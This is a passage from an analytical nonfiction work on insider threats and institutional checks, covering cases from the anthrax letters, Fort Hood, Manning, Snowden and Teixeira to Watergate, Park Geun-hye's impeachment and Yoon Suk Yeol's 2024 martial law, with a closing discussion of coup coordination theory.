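The airlines' argument is reasonable, but they had little evidence for weighing the two risks. Pilots so rarely crash airliners deliberately that two years without another case could not show whether the rule had worked, and hijackers who exploit an open cockpit door are also rare. The airlines had to judge whether an attacker was more likely to be a pilot already in the cockpit or a passenger waiting to get in.

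## Lone insiders and the programs they led to, 2001 to 2023

A scientist alone in a laboratory at night, or a technician alone with a classified network, may have months in which to do harm, while a pilot alone in a cockpit has minutes. Between 2001 and 2023, four American insiders killed people or released secrets using access that did not require a second authorized person. The government believes that a fifth, Bruce Ivins, did too.

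As far as the public evidence shows, nobody recruited these lone insiders, so most were not compromised insiders in the strict sense. But a bribed or persuaded person in the same job would have had the same opportunity.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and two U.S. senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five of them died. The FBI eventually concluded that Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, had prepared and mailed the spores alone, as CBS News reported. He died of an apparently deliberate overdose in 2008, after learning that the Justice Department planned to indict him, so the case never went to trial.

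Ivins looked after the flask that the FBI identified as the source of the spores in the letters. The FBI counted more than 100 other people with access to that material. The institute let scientists work alone in its containment laboratories at night, and Ivins did so unusually often in the weeks before the mailings. He told investigators that he wanted to get away from trouble at home. A two-person rule would have made it harder for anyone to prepare spores there unseen and, if Ivins was innocent, would have given him a witness.

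An independent review by a National Academies committee found that "the scientific evidence alone" was not enough to prove that Ivins was responsible (quoted in KUNC, 2011). The National Academies also noted that in 2001 the federal government had no systematic record of which laboratories held anthrax. A 1996 law mainly covered transfers between laboratories.

A month after the scientific review, a panel made up mostly of psychiatrists published its study of Ivins's sealed medical records. According to Lawfare, the panel found that his decades of mental problems should have kept him from getting a security clearance or working with dangerous pathogens. Good Morning America quoted the panel's finding that the disqualifying information was "readily available in the medical record", had anyone pursued it. Some of his colleagues had also seen signs of his problems. In 2000 he described paranoid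 and delusional thoughts in emails to a former co-worker.

The panel also called his psychiatric history considerable circumstantial evidence of guilt, which is harder to accept. Its members were studying a man the government had already named as the killer, and many people with similar histories never hurt anyone. The panel did not try to profile a bioterrorist, and none of its members believed that such a profile exists, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012). His history could justify removing him from an anthrax laboratory without showing that he mailed the letters.

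### Screening laboratory scientists

While the investigation was still under way, Congress passed laws in 2001 and 2002 that required every laboratory to register with the government if it held a "select agent", meaning a pathogen or toxin on a federal list of the most dangerous. Anyone who wanted unescorted access had to pass a Security Risk Assessment. Applicants give their fingerprints and answer questions about crimes, drugs and mental health, and the FBI checks them against federal databases. The law bars several groups, including felons, users of illegal drugs, people with suspected terrorist ties and anyone a court has committed to a mental institution.

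Ivins kept his access for years after these rules took effect. He had received treatment and medication for his troubles, but as far as is publicly known, nobody had committed him to an institution before July 2008, in the last weeks of his life.

After his death, the government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether laboratories needed something closer to the PRP, with its medical reviews, interviews and continuing observation. NSABB's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) advised against a formal national program. The board agreed on the qualities of a reliable scientist but found no objective way to measure some of them. It also found little evidence that the tests used in nuclear programs could identify someone planning an attack. Psychological tests often detect major mental illness but are very poor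 at detecting malicious intent. Credit checks mean little in a workforce that ranges from graduate students to tenured professors.

NSABB also pointed out that pathogens are harder to guard than nuclear weapons components. A stolen component will be missing from inventory, but most select agents occur in nature, and someone can grow a large quantity from a tiny sample while the original vial stays in the freezer. The board feared that heavy screening would drive talented young researchers into other fields and push research abroad. Such screening might even increase the insider threat by isolating the remaining scientists from their colleagues.

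These are good arguments, but NSABB also relied on a weak statistic. Fewer than 1 percent of applicants fell into a prohibited category, and the board took this as a sign that institutions were already weeding out unsuitable people. But a check for felons, fugitives and suspected terrorists would fail very few scientists, no matter how carefully their employers screened them. The board also acknowledged that nobody had briefed it on what the anthrax investigation had found about personnel reliability, although that case had prompted the question of insider threats.

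Imperiale, in *Public Consultation on Personnel Reliability*, recorded a general lack of support among scientists for two-person control at a meeting that NSABB held in April 2009. A second person costs money and may face the same infection risk, and could easily miss someone across the room pocketing a smear of bacteria. A partner would be more likely to notice someone drying and packing spores, because that takes much longer.

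The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) put more weight on monitoring people after they start work, because people accused in major American spying and terrorism cases had already passed screening. As a compromise, the government has since 2013 required laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents, including anthrax, to assess people's suitability before giving them access and to keep assessing it afterwards, partly through reports from colleagues. No one has repeated the anthrax letters of 2001, but no one had mailed such letters in the earlier decades of laxer rules either, so the lack of a repeat is weak evidence that the new rules work.

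### Fort Hood

Major Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, shot and killed 13 people and wounded about 30 at Fort Hood, Texas, on 5 November 2009. His rank and uniform gave him access to a building full of soldiers preparing to deploy, and he brought his own pistol. Two-person control cannot stop an attack like this, so preventing it depended on somebody acting on what Hasan had been saying for years.

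At the Walter Reed medical center, he had defended Osama bin Laden and justified suicide bombing in front of colleagues and supervisors. An FBI-led terrorism task force in San Diego had also obtained emails between him and a foreign extremist, whom the press identified as the preacher Anwar al-Awlaki.

Bunn and Sagan, drawing on a study by the political scientist Amy Zegart, explain why nobody removed him:

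- Removing an officer on security grounds was slow and laborious, and the Army was short of psychiatrists and of mid-ranking officers.
- Detailed notes on his conduct stayed in a local file, which the Army destroyed when an officer moved on. The evaluations that followed him were all positive, although his work was very poor.
- Hasan was about to transfer to Fort Hood, so his superiors at Walter Reed could leave the problem to someone else. Soldiers call this practice "packaged for export".
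- Some officers feared that disciplining a Muslim for political statements would look like discrimination.

The FBI's San Diego task force wanted an investigation, but its Washington task force had jurisdiction and gave the matter a lower priority. Each office thought the other was watching Hasan's later messages, but neither was. A junior official in Washington read Hasan's positive evaluations and decided that the emails were part of a research project.

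The evaluations misled that official, as a forged order might mislead a launch crew. He was supposed to be a separate check on Hasan, but he relied on paperwork from the same officers who had avoided the problem. Interviewing one candid colleague would have given him independent evidence. The Army disciplined nine officers in 2011.

### Manning and the order of 2011

While the military was reviewing the Fort Hood shooting, Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, was copying hundreds of thousands of secret documents. Her job gave her access to a network that carried far more than she needed, and she could write files to a disc without anyone's approval. In early 2010 she smuggled out reports on the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan on a disc she had labeled as pop music. She later copied diplomatic cables, and she sent all of these documents to the website WikiLeaks.

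Manning's sergeant had written several memos about her unstable behavior, and a fellow soldier later testified that she had warned the sergeant about Manning's disloyal remarks before the unit left for Iraq. The Army did not take Manning off intelligence work until May 2010, after she struck a colleague. An outsider, the hacker Adrian Lamo, reported the leak after Manning confided in him online.

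The Defense Department then disabled most computers' ability to write secret files to removable media, and required two people to handle transfers from classified to unclassified systems. In October 2011 President Obama signed Executive Order 13587, which required every agency with classified computer networks to set up an insider-threat program. A national task force wrote minimum standards, which he issued in November 2012. Each agency had to:

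1. put a senior official in charge;
2. bring together personnel, security, counterintelligence and computer records, so that analysts could see them side by side;
3. monitor what people do on classified networks;
4. train employees to recognize and report warning signs;
5. follow up the alerts, with safeguards for privacy and civil liberties.

Combining records addresses the failure in Hasan's case, where no one saw his local file, his evaluations and his emails together. Network monitoring is meant to catch someone like Manning, whose downloads were far outside her duties.

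Agencies were slow to comply. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that only three of the six parts of the Defense Department it examined had defined normal activity on their networks. Without that baseline, software can't detect unusual downloads. In 2022 the department's inspector general found that its insider-threat offices did not consistently report incidents to the center that was supposed to combine them.

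### Snowden and the two-person rule

Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii, gave journalists a large collection of secret files in June 2013. Agencies had received the minimum standards only months earlier, so his case is not a fair test of them. System administrators maintain computers and can often read, copy or delete other people's files. Snowden had worked as one, and no second person had to approve his copying.

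Accounts of the warning signs conflict. The New York Times reported that a CIA supervisor had put a critical note in Snowden's file in 2009 and that it never reached the NSA, but the CIA disputed part of this story. The NSA told Congress that a civilian employee had typed his own password into Snowden's computer at Snowden's request, not knowing that Snowden could capture it. Snowden has denied stealing passwords. If the NSA's account is right, he widened his access by deceiving a colleague.

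Within two weeks of the first stories, the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, told Congress that the agency would introduce a two-person rule for system administrators. An administrator who wanted to copy sensitive data or enter a server room would need a second authorized person. In August he said he planned to replace about 90 percent of the agency's roughly 1,000 administrators with automated systems.

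In 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general reported that the NSA had not fully implemented its new controls on privileged users and could not show that it had reduced their number. In 2018 the NSA's own inspector general found that the agency still had not properly implemented two-person access at its data centers and equipment rooms. Another contractor, Harold Martin, took classified material home for about 20 years until the FBI arrested him in August 2016, more than three years after Alexander's promise.

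These cases show how hard it is to apply a two-person rule to work that people do hundreds of times a day, not that a working rule fails. A missile crew may never turn its keys for a real launch, but an administrator who needs a partner for every routine repair has a strong reason to get a quick approval from whoever sits nearby. Administrators may also run the monitoring software. Bunn and Sagan note that Robert Hanssen searched the FBI's database for his own name to find out whether anyone was investigating him.

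### Jack Teixeira's unit

By 2022, insider-threat programs had existed for a decade, and the Defense Department was checking its clearance holders' records continuously. Jack Teixeira, a junior airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, still posted secret documents in online chat groups for more than a year. He maintained computer systems for an intelligence wing on Cape Cod, and his Top Secret clearance let him read intelligence unrelated to his job.

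The Air Force inspector general investigated how the wing had allowed this. The U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit* explains that the inquiry covered both compliance with the rules and the atmosphere in the unit. Investigators found that although the night shift was a crew of three, its members were at times alone for hours in a facility full of top-secret material, and nobody controlled what they printed.

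Colleagues saw Teixeira taking notes on intelligence, heard him ask oddly specific questions after a briefing, and later caught him again reading material outside his job. Supervisors told him to stop, but he kept his access. CBS News reported that the unit mishandled at least four security incidents, although his supervisors did not know he was posting the documents.

The inspector general found that a few people knew most of the story and deliberately withheld details from security officials because they feared the officials might "overreact". Investigators concluded that the leaks would probably have ended months earlier if any of these people had come forward.

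The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, relieved the wing's commander and took the intelligence group off its mission, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023). Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had already ordered changes that July, including a new office to oversee user monitoring across the department's networks and a plan for officers to control top-secret material. These changes should make it harder to print secrets unnoticed on a night shift, but they don't remove colleagues' reasons for keeping quiet.

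### Why colleagues stay silent

Bunn and Sagan cite a 2008 Carnegie Mellon University study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure. It found that supervisors or coworkers had noticed concerning behavior by 97 percent of the insiders before the attack, and that their organizations had ignored the signs. In 92 percent of cases, the attack followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, demotion or dispute.

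The 97 percent figure makes prevention look easier than it is. The researchers started with known saboteurs and looked back, when colleagues had reason to remember odd behavior. They did not count employees who behaved just as oddly and did no harm. Saboteurs are rare, like the spies in the polygraph example, so most people who show such signs are probably innocent.

Larger collections of cases have the same difficulty. *Common Sense Guide* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) draws on more than 3,000 incidents in which a court convicted the insider or found them liable. These incidents are a rich source on how attacks unfold, but they include only people who did something wrong.

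Sharif Mobley's case shows how ambiguous a warning sign can be when it appears. Between 2002 and 2008 he worked as a laborer at five American nuclear power plants, where he could move around without an escort, except in the most sensitive areas. He called non-Muslim coworkers infidels and told members of his union, "We are brothers in the union, but if a holy war comes, look out." The rules required coworkers to report suspicious behavior, but apparently none did. In March 2010 Yemeni authorities arrested him on suspicion of involvement with al-Qaeda, and he shot a guard while trying to escape.

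A coworker could easily have taken Mobley's remark for a joke in bad taste, and reporting it might have cost a fellow union member his job. Mobley is not known to have harmed any of the plants. Bunn and Sagan treat the case as a plain failure to see red flags. They are right that security staff should have heard about the remark, but a coworker had understandable reasons to stay silent.

Hasan's superiors avoided trouble for themselves, while Teixeira's colleagues feared that the response would be out of proportion. In both cases, reporting was sure to have bad consequences for the person who did it, while the harm it might prevent seemed unlikely. In a 2003 study for the Defense Department, Suzanne Wood and Joanne Marshall-Mies found that people were willing to report clear security violations but reluctant to report a colleague's drinking or other personal problems. Researchers at the same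 center later produced a more precise list of what to report.

More witnesses help less than one might expect. If five colleagues notice something and each has an independent 10 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 percent

But colleagues in one unit share a commander, a workload and a view of what security officers do with reports. If all five stay silent for the same reason, the chance that anyone reports may be little better than 10 percent. An organization could probably gain more by letting them report outside the unit and by making the first response milder than removal. The PRP's temporary suspension is one such response, although even that can feel like a punishment.

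NSABB wanted laboratories to dispel the idea that reporting is "snitching", since odd behavior usually has a temporary cause such as a divorce or a death in the family. It also wanted protection for people who report in good faith, safeguards against malicious reports, and a separate way for students to report concerns about a senior scientist.

### What watching everyone costs

The anthrax investigation seriously harmed an innocent man. Before the FBI turned to Ivins, it spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, another scientist who had worked at the same institute. Agents followed him openly, the attorney general called him a "person of interest" on television, and he lost his job. In 2008 the government settled his lawsuit for about $5.8 million and then cleared him. An insider-threat program that flags hundreds of people will seldom treat anyone this badly, but quietly losing access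 can also end a career, and the person may never learn why.

Surveillance can also damage the trust that reporting depends on. Bunn and Sagan argue that disgruntled employees are more likely to become threats and less likely to report odd behavior, and that fair complaint procedures and better bosses cost little. Gardner and colleagues also recommend positive incentives, and present evidence that insiders misbehave less where staff feel supported. This correlation suggests that a program that makes everyone feel like a suspect could lose some of the reports it needs. It doesn't prove that support prevents misconduct, because badly run organizations may have both unhappy staff and weak controls.

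Insider-threat programs can discourage whistleblowers from speaking up, and this harm is the hardest to measure. Executive Order 13587 prohibits the programs from seeking to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. Monitoring software cannot distinguish whistleblowing from spying, because an employee gathering evidence of wrongdoing may open the same files as a spy. The danger extends beyond the intelligence agencies. While investigating a leak of confidential business information, the Food and Drug Administration secretly monitored the computers of scientists who had complained about the safety of medical devices, and captured their messages to congressional staff.

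Snowden's leak is the most disputed example. His critics say he took far more than he needed to expose any abuse, and much of what he took concerned foreign intelligence. But he also revealed that the NSA was collecting the telephone records of millions of Americans. Congress ended that program in 2015, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that it had been unlawful. A control that stopped him would have protected both legitimate secrets and an illegal program.

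Two-person control over bulk copying and printing has less of this drawback than constant monitoring. It restricts a few dangerous acts and doesn't require anyone to judge a colleague's opinions, debts or state of mind. An employee who has seen wrongdoing can still take a complaint to an inspector general or a congressional committee without copying the files, though this is of little use if the people who receive the complaint answer to the leader it concerns.

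## Constitutional checks on a compromised leader, 1787 to 2026

When the suspected insider is the head of government, the people who would normally investigate him work for him. He can often dismiss them, and he may command the soldiers who would have to remove him. The delegates who drafted the American constitution in Philadelphia in 1787 faced this problem because they were creating a president who would command the armed forces.

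### Madison's means and motives

James Madison explained the design of the constitution's checks in the Federalist essays, which he, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay wrote for New York newspapers to win support for the constitution. In Federalist 47 he defined tyranny as the collection of legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands, even if those who held it were elected. Critics complained that the constitution mixed these powers, for example by letting the president veto laws. Madison replied that some mixing was necessary, because a branch with no part in another's decisions cannot block them. He saw the danger in one branch holding the whole power of another.

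James Madison argued in Federalist 48 that writing down the limits of each office was not enough. Several states had set clear limits, which he called "parchment barriers", but nobody had both the power and a reason to defend them. Virginia's constitution required the three branches of government to be separate, but Thomas Jefferson complained that its legislature had often decided matters that belonged to the courts. In Pennsylvania, a council that reviewed the state's government in 1783 and 1784 found that the legislature had repeatedly broken the constitution.

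Madison's remedy, set out in Federalist 51, was to give officeholders in each branch the "constitutional means" to resist the other branches and the "personal motives" to do so. Most historians now attribute the essay to Madison, though the Avalon Project's *Federalist 51* (2024) still credits "Hamilton or Madison". Teaching American History's *Federalist No. 51* explains that, with a few exceptions, one branch should not appoint another's members or set their pay. A judge whose salary the legislature could cut would be independent in name only. Presidents choose federal judges with the Senate's consent, but Madison expected permanent tenure to soon end any sense of dependence on those who appointed them.

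The motive comes from tying a politician's pride and prospects to the office. A senator who lets a president ignore the Senate becomes less important himself. The means are specific powers:

| Check | What it can block | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | A bill passed by Congress | Two-thirds of both chambers can override it |
| Two chambers | A law that only one chamber wants | Does not touch acts that need no new law |
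| Courts | An unlawful act by either branch | Someone must bring a case, and officials must obey the ruling |
| Impeachment | Anything further the officeholder might do | Slow, and conviction takes two-thirds of the Senate |

Madison thought the legislature was the most dangerous branch in a republic, so he wanted to split it in two and give the president a veto. Both work like a second key, because a law needs several bodies to agree. A president usually needs no such agreement to give orders to his own officials or troops, and his sole authority over nuclear weapons is the extreme case. The courts and impeachment mostly check such orders only afterwards.

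### When one party holds several branches

By the mid-1790s American politicians were forming parties, which gave members of Congress a loyalty that competed with the one to their own branch. "Separation of Parties, Not Powers", by the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes, argued in the Harvard Law Review in 2006 that the rivalry between Congress and the president can nearly disappear when one party controls both. NYU Law's *A Theory of Government Reenvisioned* summarizes Pildes's thesis as the claim that competition between parties, rather than between branches, drives government.

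A president and a Senate majority from the same party resemble two keyholders who both profit from opening the vault and so don't need to conspire. A senator risks losing his seat if he opposes a president his voters admire, so the popularity that emboldens the president also weakens the senator's motive to resist.

Convicting an impeached president takes 67 of 100 senators, so 34 loyal senators can block it whatever the evidence. In February 2021, 57 senators voted to convict Donald Trump of inciting the attack on the Capitol, ten fewer than needed. Seven of them belonged to his own party.

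The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) points out that members of Congress who resist only presidents of the other party are not doing what Madison expected. Their resistance may still stop a bad order, but it ends when their own party wins the presidency. In an abstract posted on the Election Law Blog, Stephen Gardbaum extends the argument to every form of government and adds that the voting system matters because it affects how many parties there are and who wins.

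Officials sometimes break with their party, despite the tendency Levinson and Pildes described. Richard Nixon, Park Geun-hye and Yoon Suk Yeol all lost the presidency after some members of their own parties turned against them.

### Nixon and the special prosecutor

In June 1972 burglars working for Nixon's re-election campaign broke into the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building in Washington. Six days later, in a conversation that his own recording system taped, Nixon approved a plan to have the CIA ask the FBI to hold back its investigation.

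By October 1973 a special prosecutor, Archibald Cox, was demanding White House tapes. On 20 October Nixon ordered Attorney General Elliot Richardson to dismiss him. Richardson, who had promised the Senate not to dismiss Cox without grave cause, refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused. The next official in line, Robert Bork, had made no such promise, and he dismissed Cox that evening.

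Nixon had Cox fired even though two officials refused to do it, because he needed only one willing official and could keep asking the next in line. If each official independently has an 80 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them refuse is about 51 percent for three officials and 11 percent for ten.

The refusals were effective because of the public outcry that followed. Within days members of the House were preparing for impeachment and Nixon had agreed to surrender some tapes. By 1 November he had accepted a new special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski. In mid-November a federal judge ruled that Cox's dismissal had been illegal, but the ruling did not reinstate him.

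A less public refusal had worked the year before. In September 1972 the White House counsel, John Dean, gave the head of the Internal Revenue Service, Johnnie Walters, a list of several hundred of Nixon's political opponents to investigate. Walters took it to his superior, Treasury Secretary George Shultz, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked the list in a safe. Nixon never replaced either man with someone who would comply.

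Formal checks ended Nixon's presidency in the summer of 1974. In July the Supreme Court ordered him, 8–0, to hand over more tapes. Three of the eight justices were his own appointees, whom he couldn't remove. Days later, six of the 17 Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee joined the Democrats in recommending impeachment. On 5 August Nixon released the recording from June 1972. The committee's other Republicans then turned against him, and party leaders told him he had perhaps 15 supporters left in the Senate, far short of the 34 he needed to avoid conviction. He resigned on 9 August.

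Democrats controlled both chambers throughout, so Levinson and Pildes can explain why Congress investigated so hard. They have more trouble explaining why Republicans deserted Nixon and why justices he had appointed ruled against him. The justices behaved as Madison had hoped. Most of the Republicans turned against Nixon only when they could read his own words, and without the tape enough of them might have stayed loyal to keep him in office. Even with the tape, he remained commander-in-chief for more than nine months after dismissing Cox. That is presumably why Defense Secretary Schlesinger may have tried to improvise a check on nuclear orders near the end of Nixon's presidency.

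### Park and her confidante

Nixon abused power for his own ends. Park Geun-hye, who became president of South Korea in 2013, is a closer match for a compromised insider because she used her office to serve a private friend. The friend, Choi Soon-sil, had known Park for about forty years and held no government post or security clearance.

On 24 October 2016 the broadcaster JTBC reported that a tablet computer linked to Choi contained drafts of presidential speeches, which she had received before Park delivered them. Investigators also found that, after pressure from the president's office, large companies had paid about 77 billion won (then some $70 million) to two foundations that Choi controlled. Park admitted that she had consulted Choi about speeches but denied seeking private gain. The criminal courts treated the two as accomplices, but it remains unclear how far Choi manipulated Park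 and how far they simply cooperated.

The checks did little for more than three and a half years because few people outside Park's circle knew about Choi. In 2014 a newspaper published a leaked memo from the president's office alleging that Choi's former husband was meddling in state affairs. Park dismissed it as rumor, and prosecutors charged officials with leaking it. The Constitutional Court later found that she had hidden Choi's role and attacked those who raised suspicions, so neither the Assembly nor the press could act as a check on her.

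After the JTBC report, the checks worked fast. Huge crowds demonstrated every weekend, and on 9 December the National Assembly impeached Park by 234 votes to 56, with 200 needed. Her opponents held 172 seats, so at least 62 members of her own party must have voted against her. The Constitutional Court removed her in March 2017, 91 days after the vote (Hong, *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*). She later went to prison for abuse of power and other crimes. According to DW, Yoon Suk Yeol, then a prosecutor, played a key part in her downfall.

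The delay before October 2016 is more worrying than the later defections are reassuring. A legislature can't react to influence it doesn't know about, and the officials who tried to reveal Choi's influence ended up in court. Choi was also careless enough to leave a computer where journalists could find it.

### Six hours of martial law

Yoon won the presidency in 2022, but opposition parties controlled the National Assembly. On the night of 3 December 2024 he declared martial law, which the constitution reserves for war or a comparable emergency. The constitution also requires the cabinet to deliberate first and the president to lift martial law if a majority of all 300 Assembly members demands it.

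The cabinet put up little resistance. The Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) reports that Yoon called 11 members to his office shortly beforehand, and that several later testified that he simply told them his decision. He left out others or told them too late. A president appoints his ministers and their advice does not bind him, so a full discussion might not have stopped him either, although it could have warned more people. The Assembly had to act within hours:

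- At about 10:30 p.m. Yoon declared martial law on television.
- By about 11 p.m. a military decree had banned all activity by the Assembly and the political parties. Police closed off the Assembly building, and some lawmakers climbed the walls to get in.
- Around midnight soldiers began arriving by helicopter. Some broke windows to enter the main building, where staff held them back with barricades and fire extinguishers.
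- At about 1 a.m., two and a half hours after the declaration, the lawmakers inside voted by 190 to 0 to end martial law.
- At about 4:30 a.m. Yoon lifted it.

The troops had orders to prevent that vote. The Constitutional Court found that Yoon had told the special forces command and others to break down the doors and drag people out before enough members could gather, according to the ruling translated in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025). He telephoned the national police chief six times. The defense minister, Kim Yong-hyun, had officers look for 14 people they might arrest, including the speaker of the Assembly and party leaders.

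Several people who received such orders did not carry them out. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-geun, who led the special forces, testified that he did not pass on the order to drag out lawmakers as a command. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command said he told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge over the Han River. Hong Jang-won, deputy head of the intelligence service, heard the names of people to be located but did nothing to find them. Others obeyed more fully, including police who blocked the gates and soldiers who forced their way in.

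Everyone who testified that he had stalled had a reason to say so once martial law had failed, and Kwak himself faced criminal charges. But the main claim about the orders has held up. Dong-Ilbo's *Court rejects Yoon's martial law claim* (2026) reports that the judges at Yoon's insurrection trial believed the commanders over him. The outcome also fits the commanders' account, because lawmakers still voted even though armed special forces were in the building for some time.

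The Constitutional Court credited public resistance and what it called the "passive execution of duties" by soldiers and police. The formal check and the individual refusals depended on each other. The motion needed 151 votes, so removing 40 of the 190 lawmakers would have defeated it. Soldiers who stalled needed something to wait for, and the vote gave them a lawful reason to leave. The vote alone might not have ended the crisis. The trial court found that Yoon had told another commander to keep going even if the motion passed, since he could declare martial law a second or third time.

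### How far party loyalty broke

On 7 December most of Yoon's party walked out of the first impeachment vote, leaving too few members for it to pass. A week later the Assembly impeached him by 204 to 85, with 12 votes from his party, according to CSIS's *The Next Critical Step in South Korea's Impeachment*.

| Vote in the National Assembly | Votes needed | Votes in favor | From the president's party |
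|---|---|---|---|
| Impeaching Park, 2016 | 200 | 234 | at least 62 of 128 |
| Ending martial law, 2024 | 151 | 190 | 18 of 108 |
| Impeaching Yoon, 2024 | 200 | 204 | 12 of 108 |

The opposition could have ended martial law without any help from Yoon's party, which fits Levinson and Pildes's argument well. Impeachment needed defectors, but only eight. If Yoon's party had held 151 seats and the same share, one in nine, had deserted him, the motion would have received about 166 votes and failed by 34. With a majority, though, he would have had less reason to declare martial law. Far more of Park's party had abandoned her for a less violent offense, so the gravity of a leader's offense is a poor guide to how many allies will leave.

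On 4 April 2025 all eight sitting justices of South Korea's Constitutional Court voted to remove Yoon. Removal takes six votes on the nine-seat court, and one seat was vacant, so three dissenters could have kept him in office. He had held no power since the Assembly's vote in December, because impeachment immediately suspends a South Korean president. An impeached American president keeps his powers until the Senate convicts him.

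Arresting him was harder than suspending him. In January 2025 his security service put up barricades at the presidential residence and turned investigators away, as The Korea Herald's *Supreme Court upholds Yoon's 7-year sentence for obstructing arrest* recounts. They detained him on a second attempt on 15 January, when most of his guards did not resist. The courts have since ruled in several cases:

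| Case against Yoon | Latest judgment | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading an insurrection | Life in prison, February 2026 | Appeal ruling due on 26 January 2027 |
| Obstructing arrest and bypassing the cabinet | Seven years | Final since July 2026 |
| Sending drones over Pyongyang | 23 years, reduced from 30 on 4 December 2026 | Decided on first appeal |
| Lying under oath | Acquitted | Final since November 2026 |

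In the insurrection appeal, prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026). The trial judges convicted Yoon because he sent troops to stop the Assembly from functioning, not simply because he declared martial law unlawfully. Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026) explains that they feared convicting a president for an unlawful declaration alone would deter presidents from using the army in a real emergency.

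### What Yoon believed about elections

Soldiers also went to the National Election Commission that night, where they took the phones of staff on duty and recorded the computer systems. On 12 December Yoon said in a televised speech that he had ordered the inspection because he doubted the systems were secure. At the impeachment trial, his side argued that martial law was partly a response to suspected election fraud. Right-wing YouTube channels had promoted such claims for years, but no court or official inquiry had found fraud that changed a result.

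He may have believed the election fraud claims. Occupying the commission did nothing to stop the Assembly from voting, and someone who expected to find proof would record its systems. But his speech declaring martial law did not mention election fraud, and he has also said that he only wanted to warn the public about the opposition's abuse of power. His conviction in the drone case makes his stated reasons harder to trust. Kyunghyang Shinmun reports that the trial court found he had sent the drones to create the national emergency he needed. Yoon maintains that they were a response to North Korean balloons carrying trash. A man who sincerely thought his opponents had stolen an election might also feel entitled to invent a pretext, so these findings don't settle whether he believed the claims. The public record also doesn't show that anyone deliberately planted the belief in him.

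The Constitutional Court held that a suspicion of fraud is not a national crisis, so it did not have to decide whether he was sincere. It also noted that the commission had reported fixing most of the known security weaknesses before the 2024 election and had added a manual check of ballots. In Hong's summary, the court's position on the wider claim of emergency was that a president's own sense of crisis is not enough. A legal test that depends on facts outside the leader's mind works equally well whether the leader is lying or has been deceived.

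A leader's false belief is more dangerous to the constitutional system when supporters share it, because legislators who might otherwise resist the leader have to face voters who believe the same thing. *South Korean ex-President Yoon gets life for insurrection* (Babalola, 2026) describes pro-Yoon groups that were inspired by the American slogan "Stop the Steal" and rejected the verdict. After the verdict, Jang Dong-hyuk, the leader of Yoon's party, refused to cut ties with Yoon and endorsed his justification for martial law.

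### Joining the side that will win

Colonel Cho and his fellow officers had to decide what to do without knowing what other units were doing. The political scientist Naunihal Singh built a theory of military coups around this problem in *Seizing Power*, using 300 hours of interviews with participants and data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. Scholars have usually neglected failed coups, according to War on the Rocks. Singh compared them with successful ones, so he avoided the bias that comes from studying only successes.

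Singh argues that most officers care above all about ending up on the winning side, because they could lose their careers or their lives if they choose wrongly, and a split army could mean civil war. Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. Coup plotters therefore try to make success look inevitable. Australian Outlook describes how they bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined them, which Singh calls "making a fact". Officers who believe the claim then join the coup, and this makes the claim true.

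A simple calculation, which is not Singh's own, shows why this can work on officers who dislike the coup. Suppose an officer thinks it will succeed with probability *q*. If he joins and it fails, he suffers a loss *F*. If he stays out and it succeeds, he suffers a loss *S*. Joining also costs him *d*, because he thinks it is wrong. He does better by joining when

*q* > (*F* + *d*) ÷ (*F* + *S*)

With *F* and *S* both at 10 and *d* at 4, he joins if he thinks the chance of success is above 70 percent. A broadcast that raises his estimate from 50 to 80 percent changes his decision without changing his opinion of the coup. If the courts punish failed plotters twice as hard, so that *F* is 20, the threshold rises to 80 percent. If his objection is stronger than his fear of the new rulers (*d* greater than *S*), no broadcast will persuade him to join.

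If a plotter needed ten commanders and had an independent 30 percent chance of persuading each, he would get all ten about six times in a million. A radio announcement that all ten believe would persuade them all at once. It has to be public because each officer needs to know that the others have heard it too. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* traces this part of the theory to Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge, information that everyone has and that everyone knows the others have.

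The Soviet coup of August 1991, one of Singh's cases, failed partly for this reason. The plotters included the defense minister and the head of the KGB, and they controlled state television. But the acting president's hands shook at their televised press conference, and that night's main news program showed Boris Yeltsin defying the plotters from the top of a tank. By evening they no longer looked unbeatable, and the coup collapsed within three days.

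Yoon's attempt fits the theory in some ways. Lawmakers streamed live video of themselves climbing the walls, and television showed the soldiers meeting resistance, so an officer with a phone could see that the outcome was undecided. The vote then made it clear to everyone at once that Yoon was losing. However, Singh studied coups by soldiers, whereas a president who orders his own army to act starts with the advantage of legal command. The Korean officers also said that they held back because the orders were wrong, not because they expected Yoon to fail. Their conduct fits either explanation, since an officer who thinks his orders are wrong and one who is waiting to see who wins will both move slowly.

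### Replacing the people who might refuse

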